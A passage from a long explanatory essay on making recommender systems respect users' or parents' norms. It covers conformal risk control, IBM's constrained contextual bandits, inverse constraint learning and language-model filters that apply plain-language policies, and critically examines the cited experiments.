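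If the new case comes from the same pool as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its expected risk equals the average over all of them. The new user's flags are still unknown, so the formula uses the worst case, in which the user flags everything in the slate. This accounts for the extra 1/(n + 1). The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the threshold then has to remove more items to reach the same risk.

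The method requires the new case to resemble the calibration cases, which statisticians call exchangeability, and this fails if users' tastes or the catalogue shift. The strictest threshold must also keep the risk within the limit, which it does if it leaves the slate empty. Raising the threshold must never increase the risk.

A fraction can fail this last condition. Removing items can increase the flagged share, although De Toni and colleagues argue that it cannot. In an example they use for another purpose, the ranker scores an item the user will flag at 5 and three others at 1. If the user would not flag those three, a threshold between 1 and 5 removes them and raises the flagged share from 25% to 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that when the condition fails, the actual risk can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever limit is set.

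In a footnote about ranking order, De Toni and colleagues mention a way to restore the guarantee. The designer replaces the risk at each threshold with the highest risk at that threshold or any stricter one. This can make the method remove far more than necessary if the original risk rises and falls a lot. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) offers a more general solution, whose guarantee depends on how much the chosen setting would change if one case were added or removed.

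Removing items also shortens the slate. De Toni and colleagues fill the empty places with videos that the user has watched before without flagging. Their guarantee then also depends on the user not flagging such a video the second time. To make this more plausible, they use only videos that the user watched more than a minimum share of.

### What Kuaishou's users flagged

De Toni and colleagues examined one month of Kuaishou data from 2022. They kept only users who had flagged at least one video, about 29 per cent of the sample. Further filtering left 7,601 users and 56 million interactions, with a median of 4,623 videos watched per user. Even in this group, 60 per cent flagged less than 0.1 per cent of the videos they saw, and over 95 per cent flagged less than 1 per cent. The flagging rate for all users would be lower, because the analysis excluded those who flagged nothing.

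Flagged and unflagged videos had similar distributions of watch time, so watch time alone would not have identified the unwanted ones. Kuaishou also showed about 8 per cent of the users a video they had already flagged. Blocking each flagged video would have prevented that without any statistics.

Flags are so rare that a useful limit has to be very low. A limit of 5 per cent would change almost nothing for people who flag under 1 per cent of their videos, while a limit of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999 calibration cases without a single flag. A missing flag is also weak evidence of approval, because flagging on Kuaishou takes several taps and many people probably just skip a video they dislike. The flags also come from the viewer, so a parent who wanted to enforce a norm on a child's account would have to do the flagging.

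The researchers used only videos that at least one person had seen twice, which left 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and more than 3 million interactions. They tested four scoring models, each with slates of up to 20 videos, and compared removing low-scoring videos with replacing them. Over ten runs, the reduction in unwanted content met or exceeded the target for every model under both strategies.

Removing videos usually went further than the target required, and ranking quality fell steeply as the slates shrank. Replacing them preserved more of that quality. Under both strategies, the recommender found fewer of the videos users would have liked, probably because some of the new videos it removed or replaced were relevant. When the researchers allowed no unwanted content, the system had to remove or replace the entire slate.

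When the system reused any video the user had not flagged, it missed the target, because users sometimes flagged a video on the second viewing. This happened in only 0.11 per cent of repeat viewings, typically when the user had skipped the video the first time. Requiring some watch time on the first viewing was enough to meet the target again. Stricter requirements left fewer videos to reuse, so the slates became shorter.

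Surprisingly, the two scoring models that learned from flags had to replace more videos than the two that ignored them. De Toni and colleagues attribute this to flags being too scarce for those models to learn enough from them. The calibration step can still use the flags, because it only has to estimate one average for each threshold.

These results come from recorded data on one platform. The researchers knew of no other public dataset with this kind of explicit feedback, and they did not test how live users would react to seeing so many old videos.

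### A guarantee about the average

The theorem limits the expected risk, which is an average over new cases and also, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit, over the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. A 5 per cent limit would hold if every slate of 20 contained one unwanted video, or if 50 users out of 1,000 saw only unwanted videos and the rest saw none. A parent therefore learns little from the limit about whether tonight's slate is safe.

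On Kuaishou, the users who flagged most had the greatest influence on the threshold. Users who rarely flagged videos got a larger reduction than the target required, so the system removed or replaced more of the videos recommended to them than it needed to. *ReCIRC* (Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which a guarantee on the average often overprotects easy cases and underprotects hard ones. The paper's correction estimates how risk varies between inputs and adjusts the threshold accordingly. It had the lowest average risk for the worst-off group in all eight tests, but these were on tasks such as image segmentation and classification rather than recommendation.

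The same mathematics can also protect users from the filter. In *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) limit how much worse a list becomes, on average, when a system modifies it. Their method applies the modification with a probability calculated from past users' losses, and otherwise shows the original list. Graded losses are again informative. With a limit of 0.4 and two calibration users, the method applies the modification 60 per cent of the time if the losses are 1 and 0, but 70 per cent of the time if both are 0.5, although the totals are equal. This limit, too, covers only the average loss, and an individual user can lose more.

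De Toni and colleagues suggest calibrating a separate threshold for each user who has enough history. For most Kuaishou users, a month of history is not enough. The median user's 4,623 videos make about 231 slates of 20. Even if that user flagged nothing, the lowest limit the formula could support would be 1/232, or 0.43 per cent, but most of these users already flag less than 0.1 per cent of what they see.

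## The case for learning the constraint from examples

Constrained optimisation needs an unsuitability score for every film in the catalogue. With a learned constraint, the parent has to judge only some of the films, because a model estimates the scores for the rest.

### Why examples may be easier than rules

The IBM researchers start from the problem that rules can be hard to write. Nicholas Mattei, one of the four, told VentureBeat that an explicit rule set is easy to define, but that for much of what is online "you can't always write down exactly all the rules". For example, a parent who struggles to define graphic violence can still tell whether a particular film is too violent.

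Balakrishnan and colleagues also expect the teacher to be absent most of the time. A parent might mark some films as acceptable or unacceptable when opening the account, and a doctor might do the same for some prescriptions, but neither will comment on every later recommendation. The system therefore has to learn the constraint first, then apply it without further feedback.

With a learned constraint, a parent doesn't have to think of the exception for horror comedies. Suppose the parent's approval of a film is 1 minus its unsuitability, which gives the slasher 0.1 and the ghost comedy 0.9. A model that adds up a number for each genre can match both judgements with 0.1 for Horror and 0.8 for Comedy, although it would need more than one horror comedy to learn the exception reliably.

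However, a judgement of a film doesn't include the reason for it. A parent may reject one film for its gore and another for its sexual content, and a single approval score merges the two objections. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) similarly argue that representing morality as a reward allows for only one kind of moral reason, whereas people weigh several kinds. A parent who stops worrying about gore can delete the rule against it, but would have to give a learned constraint new examples.

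### Contextual bandits and Thompson sampling

The IBM method treats recommendation as a contextual bandit problem, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. At each step the system receives a context, a list of numbers c, and chooses one of several options, called arms. It then observes the reward for that arm, but not the rewards the other arms would have given. It therefore has to balance trying unfamiliar arms to gain information against choosing the arm that looks best so far.

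The method assumes that the expected reward of arm k is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context:

expected reward = μₖ · c

The weights μₖ are unknown, so the system estimates them from observed rewards. Thompson sampling keeps an estimate of each arm's weights and a measure of its uncertainty. At every step it draws a random set of plausible weights for each arm, calculates the reward those weights predict, and picks the arm with the highest prediction. It then uses the actual reward to update the estimate for that arm.

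In the simplest case, the context is always the number 1. After n trials of an arm, the estimate is the total reward divided by n + 1, and the uncertainty is proportional to 1/√(n + 1). After 99 trials, the uncertainty is a tenth of what it was at the start.

Suppose one arm has an estimated reward of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second arm looks worse, but its random draw will be higher than the first arm's about 31 per cent of the time. The system therefore keeps trying it until the uncertainty shrinks. If the second arm is in fact worse, the system then chooses it less and less.

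### Learning the constraint, then mixing it with reward

The IBM algorithm, Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, has two phases. The teaching phase lasts N questions. In each, the teacher presents a context, the system picks an arm, and the teacher says whether the choice is allowed. The system uses these replies to learn a constraint policy, a second set of weights that predicts the teacher's approval.

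In the online phase, the system draws both sets of weights for each arm and calculates

score = σ × predicted reward + (1 − σ) × predicted approval

The system picks the arm with the highest score, observes the user's response and updates the reward weights. The constraint weights don't change after teaching ends. When σ is 0, the system follows only the teacher, and when σ is 1, it follows only the user's responses. *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes a film recommender that IBM built with a slider for this balance. The recommender also highlighted the features that made a choice look rewarding or acceptable.

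Here are the scores of the six films if the system has learned the parent's approval perfectly:

| Film | Predicted reward | Approval | Score at σ = 0.25 | Score at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slasher | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| B: ghost comedy | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.825 |
| C: graphic war drama | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.575 |
| D: animated adventure | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
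| E: nature documentary | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.850 | 0.550 |
| F: teen romance | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.738 | 0.613 |

At σ = 0.25, the slate is D, B and E, with a total unsuitability of 0.1. At σ = 0.75, the slasher enters the slate, tied with the animated adventure. The slate is then B, A and D, with a total unsuitability of 1.0.

This score ranks films in the same order as the Lagrangian score with λ = (1 − σ)/σ, so moving the slider produces the same four slates as before. The slate of B, D and F, which has the highest reward of any slate without A or C, appears only when σ is between about 0.57 and 0.67. The parent would have to find that tenth of the slider's range by trial and error.

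### What the regret bounds cover

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove two upper limits on regret. The first measures regret against the best policy for reward alone and has two parts. One part, weighted by σ, is the reward lost while learning the user's tastes. It grows more slowly than the number of recommendations, so its average per recommendation shrinks. The other part, weighted by 1 − σ, is the reward lost to the constraint. It grows in direct proportion to the number of recommendations, because the system gives up some reward whenever the teacher and the user disagree, however much it has learned.

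According to the paper, the second part disappears when the constraint policy is close to the best reward policy. An intermediate step in the proof supports this, because it contains the difference between the two policies. But the final formula contains a sum of their sizes, which does not disappear even if the policies are identical.

The second theorem compares the algorithm with the best mixture of a perfectly learned reward policy and a perfectly learned constraint policy. The limit again has two parts, one that grows more slowly than the number of recommendations and one that grows more slowly than the number of teaching examples. This limit seems too optimistic unless the designer has chosen the same σ as the ideal mixture. A system that had learned both policies perfectly but weighted them differently would keep making different choices, so its losses would grow at a steady rate.

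Neither theorem bounds the number of recommendations that break the constraint, which is what the parent most wants to know. The evidence on that number comes from experiments.

### The film experiment

The researchers began with MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings. They kept the 100 users who had rated the most films and the 1,000 films with the most ratings, and filled in the missing ratings with predictions based on similar users. They then assigned each user at random to one of seven age bands, from 12–17 to 65 and over, in the proportions found in the US census.

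The data contained no constraints, so the researchers created one. They used a table of seven age bands and ten genres to specify which genres the system could recommend to each age band. A film was forbidden for an age band if any of its genres was forbidden. A table that barred Horror for teenagers would also have barred the ghost comedy.

The experiment also reversed the usual task. The films were the contexts and the users were the arms, so at each step the system received a film and chose which of the 100 users to recommend it to. If a film was unsuitable for teenagers, the system could recommend it to an adult. A service choosing for a particular child has to find a different film, so the experiment's task was probably easier.

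Teaching used 200 films that did not appear in the online phase, and the system asked between 5,000 and 100,000 questions. It chose which user to ask about by Thompson sampling in some runs and at random in others. The system then made 50,000 recommendations. For comparison, another agent had the exact table and applied it as a filter while learning the users' tastes.

The results below are averages over five repetitions with different teaching films. Behavioural error is the number of the 50,000 recommendations that broke the constraint, and regret is the average reward lost per recommendation.

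| σ | Errors after 5,000 random questions | Errors after 50,000 random questions | Errors after 100,000 random questions | Errors after 100,000 questions chosen by Thompson sampling | Regret after 100,000 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 177.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 489.0 | 0.277 |
| 0.25 | 258.4 | 6.6 | 0 | 542.4 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 646.2 | 200.2 | 212.0 | 734.2 | 0.193 |
| 0.75 | 3,044.8 | 2,582.4 | 2,416.6 | 2,412.6 | 0.181 |
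| 1 | 24,155.2 | 27,541.0 | 27,654.2 | 22,900.0 | about 0.18 |
| Exact table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.229 |

The system learned this constraint well. After only 5,000 random questions, about 0.5 per cent of its recommendations at σ = 0.25 broke the rule, and after 100,000 none did.

In that last case, its regret was also slightly lower than that of the agent with the exact table, 0.222 against 0.229. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe this as outperforming the exact rule, but the difference is too small to mean much. The regret of the agent with the exact table varied between 0.207 and 0.229 across the experiments, even though that agent did not use the teaching examples.

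The advantage is larger at σ = 0.5, where the regret is 0.193. The 212 errors explain little of it. No reward can exceed 1, so the errors could have raised the average reward by at most 212/50,000, or about 0.004. The paper does not explain the rest. The constraint score may have settled during teaching and so reduced wasteful exploration.

### Why random questions taught more

Random teaching led to fewer errors than Thompson sampling at every σ up to 0.5. At σ = 0, errors after random teaching fell from 177 to 0 as the number of questions rose from 5,000 to 100,000. With Thompson sampling, they fell from 787 to 296 after 10,000 questions but rose to 489 after 100,000. The researchers call this result surprising and offer no explanation.

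A likely reason is that Thompson sampling favors choices that earn rewards, and during teaching the reward is the teacher's approval. Once the system finds a user who is allowed to see a certain kind of film, it keeps choosing that user and seldom asks about users for whom the film might be forbidden. Random questions cover allowed and forbidden combinations evenly, so they reveal more about the boundary between them.

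A system that is still learning what a parent allows should ask about films it expects the parent to refuse. Avoiding refusals makes sense when each mistake harms someone, but asking the parent about a slasher does not expose the child to it.

### Recovering a rule that already existed

All the teaching examples came from a fixed table of ages and genres, so the experiment tested whether the system could recover a static rule. That was a reasonable first test, because every error can be counted when the rule is known. But the table also defined what counted as an error, so a static rule that matched it exactly would make none. The argument for learning from examples concerns norms that nobody can write down, and the experiment did not include any norms of that kind.

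The system also received the information it needed in a convenient form, because the rule depended on genre and the context was a list of genres. The genres named in the paper include Drama but not war, so for a given user the model would have to give the graphic war drama the same approval as any other film labelled only Drama. More examples could not correct this without an additional feature, and a fixed genre rule has the same limitation.

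The teaching also took much more work than writing the rule. The table has only 70 entries, while the smallest teaching run used 5,000 questions. The 200 teaching films and 100 users made 20,000 possible pairs, so a run of 100,000 questions covered each pair five times on average.

The comparison is less extreme for a family. Across 100 users, 5,000 questions come to about 50 each, which a patient parent could answer for one child. If the parent spent five minutes reading about each film, the 50 answers would take 250 minutes, compared with the 60 minutes assumed earlier for writing a list of excluded categories. If the parent already knew the films and needed ten seconds for each, the answers would take about eight minutes. Examples are therefore practical when the parent can choose familiar films.

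### A soft constraint with fixed mistakes

Mixing approval with reward makes the constraint soft. At σ = 1, the constraint has no weight, and more than 22,000 of the 50,000 recommendations broke it in every experiment. At σ = 0.75, it has a quarter of the weight, and around 5 per cent of recommendations broke it in most runs. A designer could instead remove every item whose predicted approval is below a threshold and then maximise reward. This would place a hard constraint on the learned score, but the researchers did not test it.

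A hard constraint would still depend on the quality of the learned score. If the model gives the graphic war drama an unsuitability of 0.1 instead of 0.8, as in the previous section's example, any threshold that admits the ghost comedy will admit the drama too.

The slider offers little protection against this mistake. With an approval of 0.9, the war drama outranks the nature documentary whenever σ is above 0.25, and it stays in the slate up to σ = 1. To remove this one misjudged film, the parent would have to choose a very strict setting for every film.

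The online phase would not correct the error either. If the child enjoys the war drama, the predicted reward may rise, but the constraint weights stay fixed. The researchers planned to let a later version question the teacher during this phase. That would help with films the system is unsure about, but nothing would prompt it to ask about a film it had confidently misjudged.

### The warfarin experiment

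The same researchers tested the method on records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose is hard to determine. The context had 39 features, such as age, sex and other medicines, and the arms were low, medium and high doses. The system earned a reward for choosing the correct dose.

The researchers invented two further features and assigned them to patients at random. They assumed that the drug would greatly reduce quality of life for patients with both features. The constraint was therefore to give these patients no dose, an option the researchers added as a fourth arm.

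After 50,000 teaching examples, the system at σ = 0.25 had about the same regret as the agent with the exact rule, but it broke the constraint in about 1,500 of 20,000 decisions (7.5 per cent). With the same σ and number of examples, the error rate for films was below 1 per cent with either teaching method. The paper notes that such a large number of features can slow learning.

The constraint also conflicted directly with the reward, since an agent could earn more only by breaking the rule. A film recommender, by contrast, can often find something that is both allowed and enjoyable. According to the paper, the other learning agents made nearly 20,000 errors, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that applied only to patients with both features. Even the 7.5 per cent result would be poor evidence for using the method in medicine, and this constraint, too, can be stated in one sentence.

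### Switching between two policies

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, extended the IBM approach to choices that affect later ones. They used the video game Pac-Man, in which the player earns points by eating dots and can earn more by eating ghosts when they are briefly vulnerable. The system had to learn a constraint against eating ghosts by watching games.

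The method first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain the demonstrators' behaviour. It describes each game by a few features, such as dots eaten, ghosts eaten, wins and losses, and looks for weights on these features that would lead a player to behave as the demonstrators did. It then trains a constraint policy on the inferred reward and a separate reward policy on the game's normal score.

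A contextual bandit called the orchestrator then decides at each step which of the two policies chooses the next move. It learns from a sum of the game's reward and the inferred reward, including the future rewards expected under each policy, with the weight between the two rewards set by the user.

When each policy played alone, the reward policy averaged 1,676 points out of a possible 2,170. The constraint policy ate only 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points, out of a possible 1,370 for a player who eats no ghosts. At moderate weights, the orchestrator learned to use the constraint policy when a ghost was vulnerable, which is the only time the player can break the constraint, and the reward policy otherwise.

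The researchers value this arrangement because an observer can always tell which policy is in control. That is more informative than a single blended score, although the two policies may still be hard to understand. The pattern was also easy to find, since the orchestrator's only information about the game was the distance to the nearest vulnerable ghost.

The balance between the policies changed abruptly. When the weight on the constraint was 0.215 or less, the system ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. A user who adjusted the weight gradually would get little warning of the change. The film slates also change in jumps, but the parent can at least look at the new slate before the child sees it.

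Here, too, the demonstrations came from a known rule. The researchers trained a player with a 1,000-point penalty for eating a ghost, had it move at random 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error, and recorded 100 games. The number of ghosts eaten was already one of the features. The system correctly inferred that eating a ghost was bad, but treated it as about four times as bad as losing the game, when the demonstrator's penalty was at most twice the penalty for losing. An error of this size matters whenever the constraint is weighed against reward.

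Later researchers have tried to avoid setting the weight by hand. *MORAL* (2022) infers it by asking questions and combines the rewards before training a single policy, instead of switching between two. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still proposes an orchestrator, which selects or blends several ethical policies, such as one that follows explicit rules and one that maximises overall benefit.

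### Inferring a constraint from what people avoid

In a related field, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the learner is given an expert's objective and has to discover the limits that the expert respects. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a grid on which an expert takes a detour to a goal. The learner first plans the direct route. Because the expert avoided that route, the learner marks it as forbidden and plans again, repeating this until its route matches the expert's.

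Each round has two steps. The learner finds the best policy under its current constraint, and then changes the constraint to exclude whatever that policy does and the expert does not. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) expresses the second step as choosing the constraint c that maximises

cost of the learner's behaviour under c − cost of the expert's behaviour under c

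Applied to films, this would let a system learn from what a parent chooses, without asking what the parent would refuse. Suppose the parent knows all six films and their predicted rewards, and picks B, D and F for the child. A and C both have higher predicted rewards than F, so a parent who cared only about the child's enjoyment would have picked them. The system can infer that the parent objects to both. It learns nothing about whether the parent objects to the nature documentary, which has the lowest predicted reward and would not have been picked anyway.

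The inference depends on knowing the reward. If the child finds war films boring, the parent may have left out C for that reason, and the system would mistake the child's taste for a norm. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of reward and constraint can fit the same behaviour, which is why most methods assume that the reward is known. Even when the reward is known, the parent's choice is consistent with either a limit of 0.3 on each film or a limit of 0.3 on the whole slate.

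Researchers have since relaxed some of these assumptions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a method for learning from demonstrators who share a constraint but have different preferences. It groups them by behaviour and learns one constraint for everyone and separate preferences for each group. A service could use a similar method for families who share a norm but have different tastes. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) train a policy to imitate behaviour that respects several types of constraint at once.

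As of October 2026, the main methods still have serious practical problems. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) points out that they usually need a great deal of trial and error, may break the constraint during training, and offer few guarantees that they will recover the right one. For a recommender, trial and error could mean showing a child unsuitable films. IBM's teaching phase avoids this because only the teacher has to consider those films.

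Zhang and colleagues propose learning constraints from an expert's demonstrations of acceptable behaviour alone. Their method first learns from the demonstrations how actions change the situation. It then simulates small changes to the expert's behaviour and looks for those that would have earned more reward. It treats these as probably forbidden, since the expert did not make them. In simulated robotics tasks, the method recovered constraints better and produced safer policies than earlier methods that learn from fixed data.

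Tests in this field share the weakness of IBM's experiment. In the standard benchmarks that Liu and colleagues list, the hidden constraint is typically a simple threshold, such as keeping a robot's horizontal position at −3 or above. Even the benchmark built from recordings of German motorway traffic uses a maximum speed of 40 metres per second and a minimum distance of 20 metres. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most tests take place in simulation, and that most methods learn fixed constraints even though real limits often depend on circumstances. The applications they discuss include driving, robotics, healthcare and sport, but not recommendation.

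The assumption that experts avoid only what is forbidden would also hold less well in recommendation. A driver can see the empty lane beside the car, so staying out of it is evidence that it is forbidden. But a parent choosing from a catalogue of thousands of films has never considered most of the ones they didn't choose. A system that treated all of those as forbidden would block far too many films, so the parent would still need to mark some as unacceptable.

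## The case for norms written in plain language and applied by a language model

A parent who refuses a film can usually give the reason in a sentence. IBM's method recorded the refusal but not the reason. A written policy uses that reason as the constraint, and a language model applies it to each film.

### From a sentence to a slate

The service sends the model a prompt containing the policy, a description of the film and an instruction to reply with a verdict or a number. The service then removes the film or lowers or raises its score, depending on the reply.

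Suppose the policy is "mild scares are fine, graphic violence is not", and the model rates the six films as the parent would. If the service removes every film rated above 0.3, the slate is B, D and F, the same as with the parent's own scores. The parent could also ask for more films about animals. If the service added 0.2 to the score of each film that fits this request, the nature documentary would rise from 0.40 to 0.60 and replace the teen romance in the slate.

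A language model can filter posts by their meaning rather than just matching words, as a keyword list does. Someone avoiding spoilers for *Dune* can ask to see no posts that reveal the plot. The model should then allow a post about erosion of coastal dunes and block one that gives away the ending without naming the film. The user can add an exception with one more clause ("unless it's a trailer") instead of a second list.

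A written policy needs very little teaching compared with a constraint learned from examples. IBM's smallest teaching run used 5,000 questions to recover a table of 70 entries. A language model has already learned from its training text roughly what people mean by graphic violence, so it can apply the policy to the first film without any examples. The parent can also edit the policy, and the next request uses the new version.

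However, the model has only the description and its training to go on, so a synopsis that leaves out the worst scene may mislead it. It also has to interpret words like "graphic", and two parents who write the same sentence may disagree about which scenes qualify. Much of the research on written policies is about finding out what a particular person means by such words.

### Helping people write the policy

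In *Promptimizer*, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) argue that people seldom start with a finished policy. At first, people can judge individual comments but struggle to describe what they want in general. Once they have seen a filter make mistakes, they would rather explain what went wrong than label more comments. Promptimizer therefore asks users for labels at the start and explanations later.

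Each policy has an overall description, a list of things to catch (positive rubrics), a list of things to leave alone (negative rubrics), and four examples. The system sends comments to the model in batches of five. It runs each batch five times, shuffling the order, and uses the majority verdict.

If the votes on a comment split, say with the model catching it in three runs and passing it in two, the policy is probably unclear about comments of that kind. Promptimizer looks for such comments when it picks 20 for the user to label. This puts the questions near the boundary between allowed and forbidden, which is close to what IBM's system should have done when questioning its teacher.

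The system handles mistakes in a similar way. The model writes a possible reason for each mistake, and the system groups mistakes with similar reasons and proposes an edit for each group. An edit can only add or rewrite a rubric, which keeps the policy readable. The system tests the proposed edits on comments the user has labelled and shows the best ones, and the user chooses which to adopt. To fix a particular mistake, the user can correct the model's explanation of it and get proposals aimed at that mistake.

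To test this, the researchers recruited 16 social media users, nearly all of them students. Each labelled 200 YouTube comments, looking either for political hate speech or for comments that shared detailed knowledge of food and culture. The system used 20 of the labelled comments to build the filter, 80 to show the user its mistakes and 100 to measure its accuracy. The researchers compared the system with ProTeGi, a method that rewrites the prompt to reduce errors on the labelled comments without consulting anyone.

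Both methods started the editing stage from the same filter, and after three rounds they did about equally well. Promptimizer's filters classified 63.8 per cent of the test comments correctly, and ProTeGi's 63.0 per cent. The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of around 0.75 for both. Those scores are higher than is possible given its precision and recall figures, so accuracy is the safer measure.

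Random guessing would have got half the comments right, so neither result is impressive, though the task was hard because the researchers kept the descriptions vague to leave room for personal judgement. Three rounds of editing raised the accuracy of Promptimizer's filters by about seven percentage points, from 57.0 per cent.

All 16 participants nevertheless preferred Promptimizer for editing, and they rated its edits easier to understand and more effective. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, which a test of 100 comments could miss. They also accept that the effort participants had put in may have biased them. The first explanation would matter a lot to a parent, because letting one slasher film through can be worse than wrongly blocking several comedies, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

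The researchers then built the method into a tool called Puffin and gave it to 10 YouTube creators for three weeks to filter comments on their own videos. Comment filtering is simpler than recommendation, but it also involves applying one person's norm to a stream of items. The creators' channels ranged from under 500 subscribers to over a million. The creators wrote 41 filters, 23 to catch unwanted comments and 18 to find welcome ones, such as ideas for new videos.

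YouTube already let creators block listed words and adjust a general sensitivity setting, but Puffin let them be more specific. One creator, who covers natural disasters, wrote a filter for people promoting conspiracy theories or political agendas. He thought he knew what he wanted until he had to label examples, and then realized, "I myself don't have very clearly formed preferences."

Most of the failures the creators described came from missing context. A filter for comments unrelated to the video did badly because the model was not given the video. Another filter, meant for attacks on the creator, also caught two viewers insulting each other. Six of the ten creators wanted to keep using Puffin, and most of the others had too few comments to need it. The trial had no comparison group, and the creators' satisfaction is the only evidence of how accurate their filters were.

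### Turning complaints into rules

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) began *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* by interviewing 15 people about the "Not Interested" button that many platforms provide. Thirteen found its options too vague to express what they objected to, and eleven worried that it would permanently remove something they only wanted to avoid for a while. One person enjoyed horror by day but hated seeing it at night, a preference that a rule banning the genre cannot express unless someone also adds a schedule.

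DiscomfortFilter is a browser extension for Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The user complains in a chat, and a language model turns the complaint into a new plain-language rule or a change to an existing one. The user can edit the wording before accepting it and can switch any rule on or off. The model compares each recommendation with every active rule, and the extension hides any recommendation that matches one.

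The chat can start from a summary of the tastes that the user's clicks seem to reveal, which often shows people something they want to disown. It can also start from a log of what the filter has hidden and why. In a one-week trial, 24 participants added about ten rules each on average and made about twelve changes to them. More than half of those changes came from conversations about the log.

After one participant looked up a few related topics, Zhihu classed her as interested in conflicts between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law. She wrote a rule against the subject, then found that the filter was also hiding parts of a novel she liked, so she added an exception for fiction. A parent who had banned Horror could likewise add an exception for ghost comedies, but would first have to notice that they were missing, which the log makes easier.

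To measure accuracy, each participant checked ten items the filter had hidden and ten it had let through. Participants wanted 173 of the 240 hidden items hidden, a precision of 72.1 per cent. The filter had also let through 32 unwanted items out of 240, so it had hidden 173 of the 205 unwanted items in the sample, which the paper reports as a recall of 84.4 per cent.

That recall figure is too high, because hidden items made up half of the sample but only 124 of the 1,093 items an average participant received. If the same rates held for the whole week, the filter correctly hid about 89 items and missed about 129, for a recall of about 41 per cent. By the same calculation, it wrongly hid about 35 items, or 4 per cent of those the participant would have accepted. In everyday use, the filter therefore under-blocked far more than it over-blocked, although participants mostly complained about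 over-blocking. They could see wrongly hidden items in the log, whereas an unwanted post that slipped through looked like any other bad recommendation.

The share of items that each rule caught fell over the following days. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Zhihu's own recommender, which received fewer clicks on the hidden subjects and began to recommend them less. This is plausible, but without a control group the researchers could not rule out that those subjects were becoming less common on the site. They also suggest that parents could use a similar tool to limit what children see, but they did not test this.

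### Finding items the platform did not offer

A browser extension that only hides posts can leave the user with too few recommendations, and it cannot correct a platform that recommends too little of something. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) lets a language model search for replacements. The user states a requirement, such as a balance of older and newer films. The model starts with a pool of the ten related films listed on a film's page and picks one whose own page might list useful candidates. The system opens that page in the background and adds its related films to the pool. After eight steps the pool holds up to 90 films, and the model chooses ten.

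The requirement that a list contain five films from before 1990 and five later ones concerns the whole list, so no method that scores films separately could enforce it. Sato tested it on public data for 100 users, with a simulated platform and GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. The platform's own lists never met the requirement, while AgentRecommender's lists did in 68 per cent of cases. Sato had removed the release years, so the model had to work out each film's age from its title alone. For household goods on Amazon, the share of lists split evenly between cheaper and more expensive products rose from 16 to 64 per cent. Searching further did not help much for these products, apparently because a product's name is a poor guide to its price.

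The comparison favored the new method because the rival agent could only reorder the platform's ten items, so it was bound to score the same as the platform. Sato also measured only whether the lists met the requirement, so a list that satisfied the parent's norm could score perfectly even if it contained nothing the child wanted to watch. He expects the chosen items to stay relevant because they are at most eight links from the starting page, but he did not check this, and no real users took part.

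In a small field study lasting several weeks, *Bonsai* (El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2025) let 15 Bluesky users build feeds by describing what they wanted to see. Participants said that the feeds helped them find relevant posts and avoid overload. They also spoke in favour of mixing these feeds with ones based on engagement, so even people who had written their own policy saw some use for predictions about what they would click.

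### Re-ranking feeds by a stated value

Policies can also come from researchers or platforms that want to change how a feed affects its readers. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) scores posts on eight attitudes that political scientists consider harmful to democracy, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence. It gives instructions for rating how strongly a post promotes each attitude, from 1 to 3, so a post's total ranges from 8 to 24.

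They first had people do the rating, to find out whether the policy was worth automating. In an online experiment, 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans read one of several versions of a feed of only political posts, or no feed. Participants then reported their feelings towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100. The table shows how much less hostile each group was than the group whose feed ranked the most engaging posts first.

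| What participants saw | Reduction in hostility (points) |
|---|---|
| High-scoring posts moved down | 4.97 |
| High-scoring posts removed and replaced | 4.48 |
| High-scoring posts behind a warning | 3.21 (not significant) |
| Newest posts first | 4.82 |
| Balance of left and right | 0.95 (not significant) |
| No feed | 8.07 |

Moving the posts down reduced hostility by 0.25 standard deviations, a small effect, and did not shorten the time people spent reading. But sorting the posts by date worked as well. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this may show the harm of ranking by engagement more than the benefit of ranking by democratic values. None of the feeds changed participants' support for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring court rulings.

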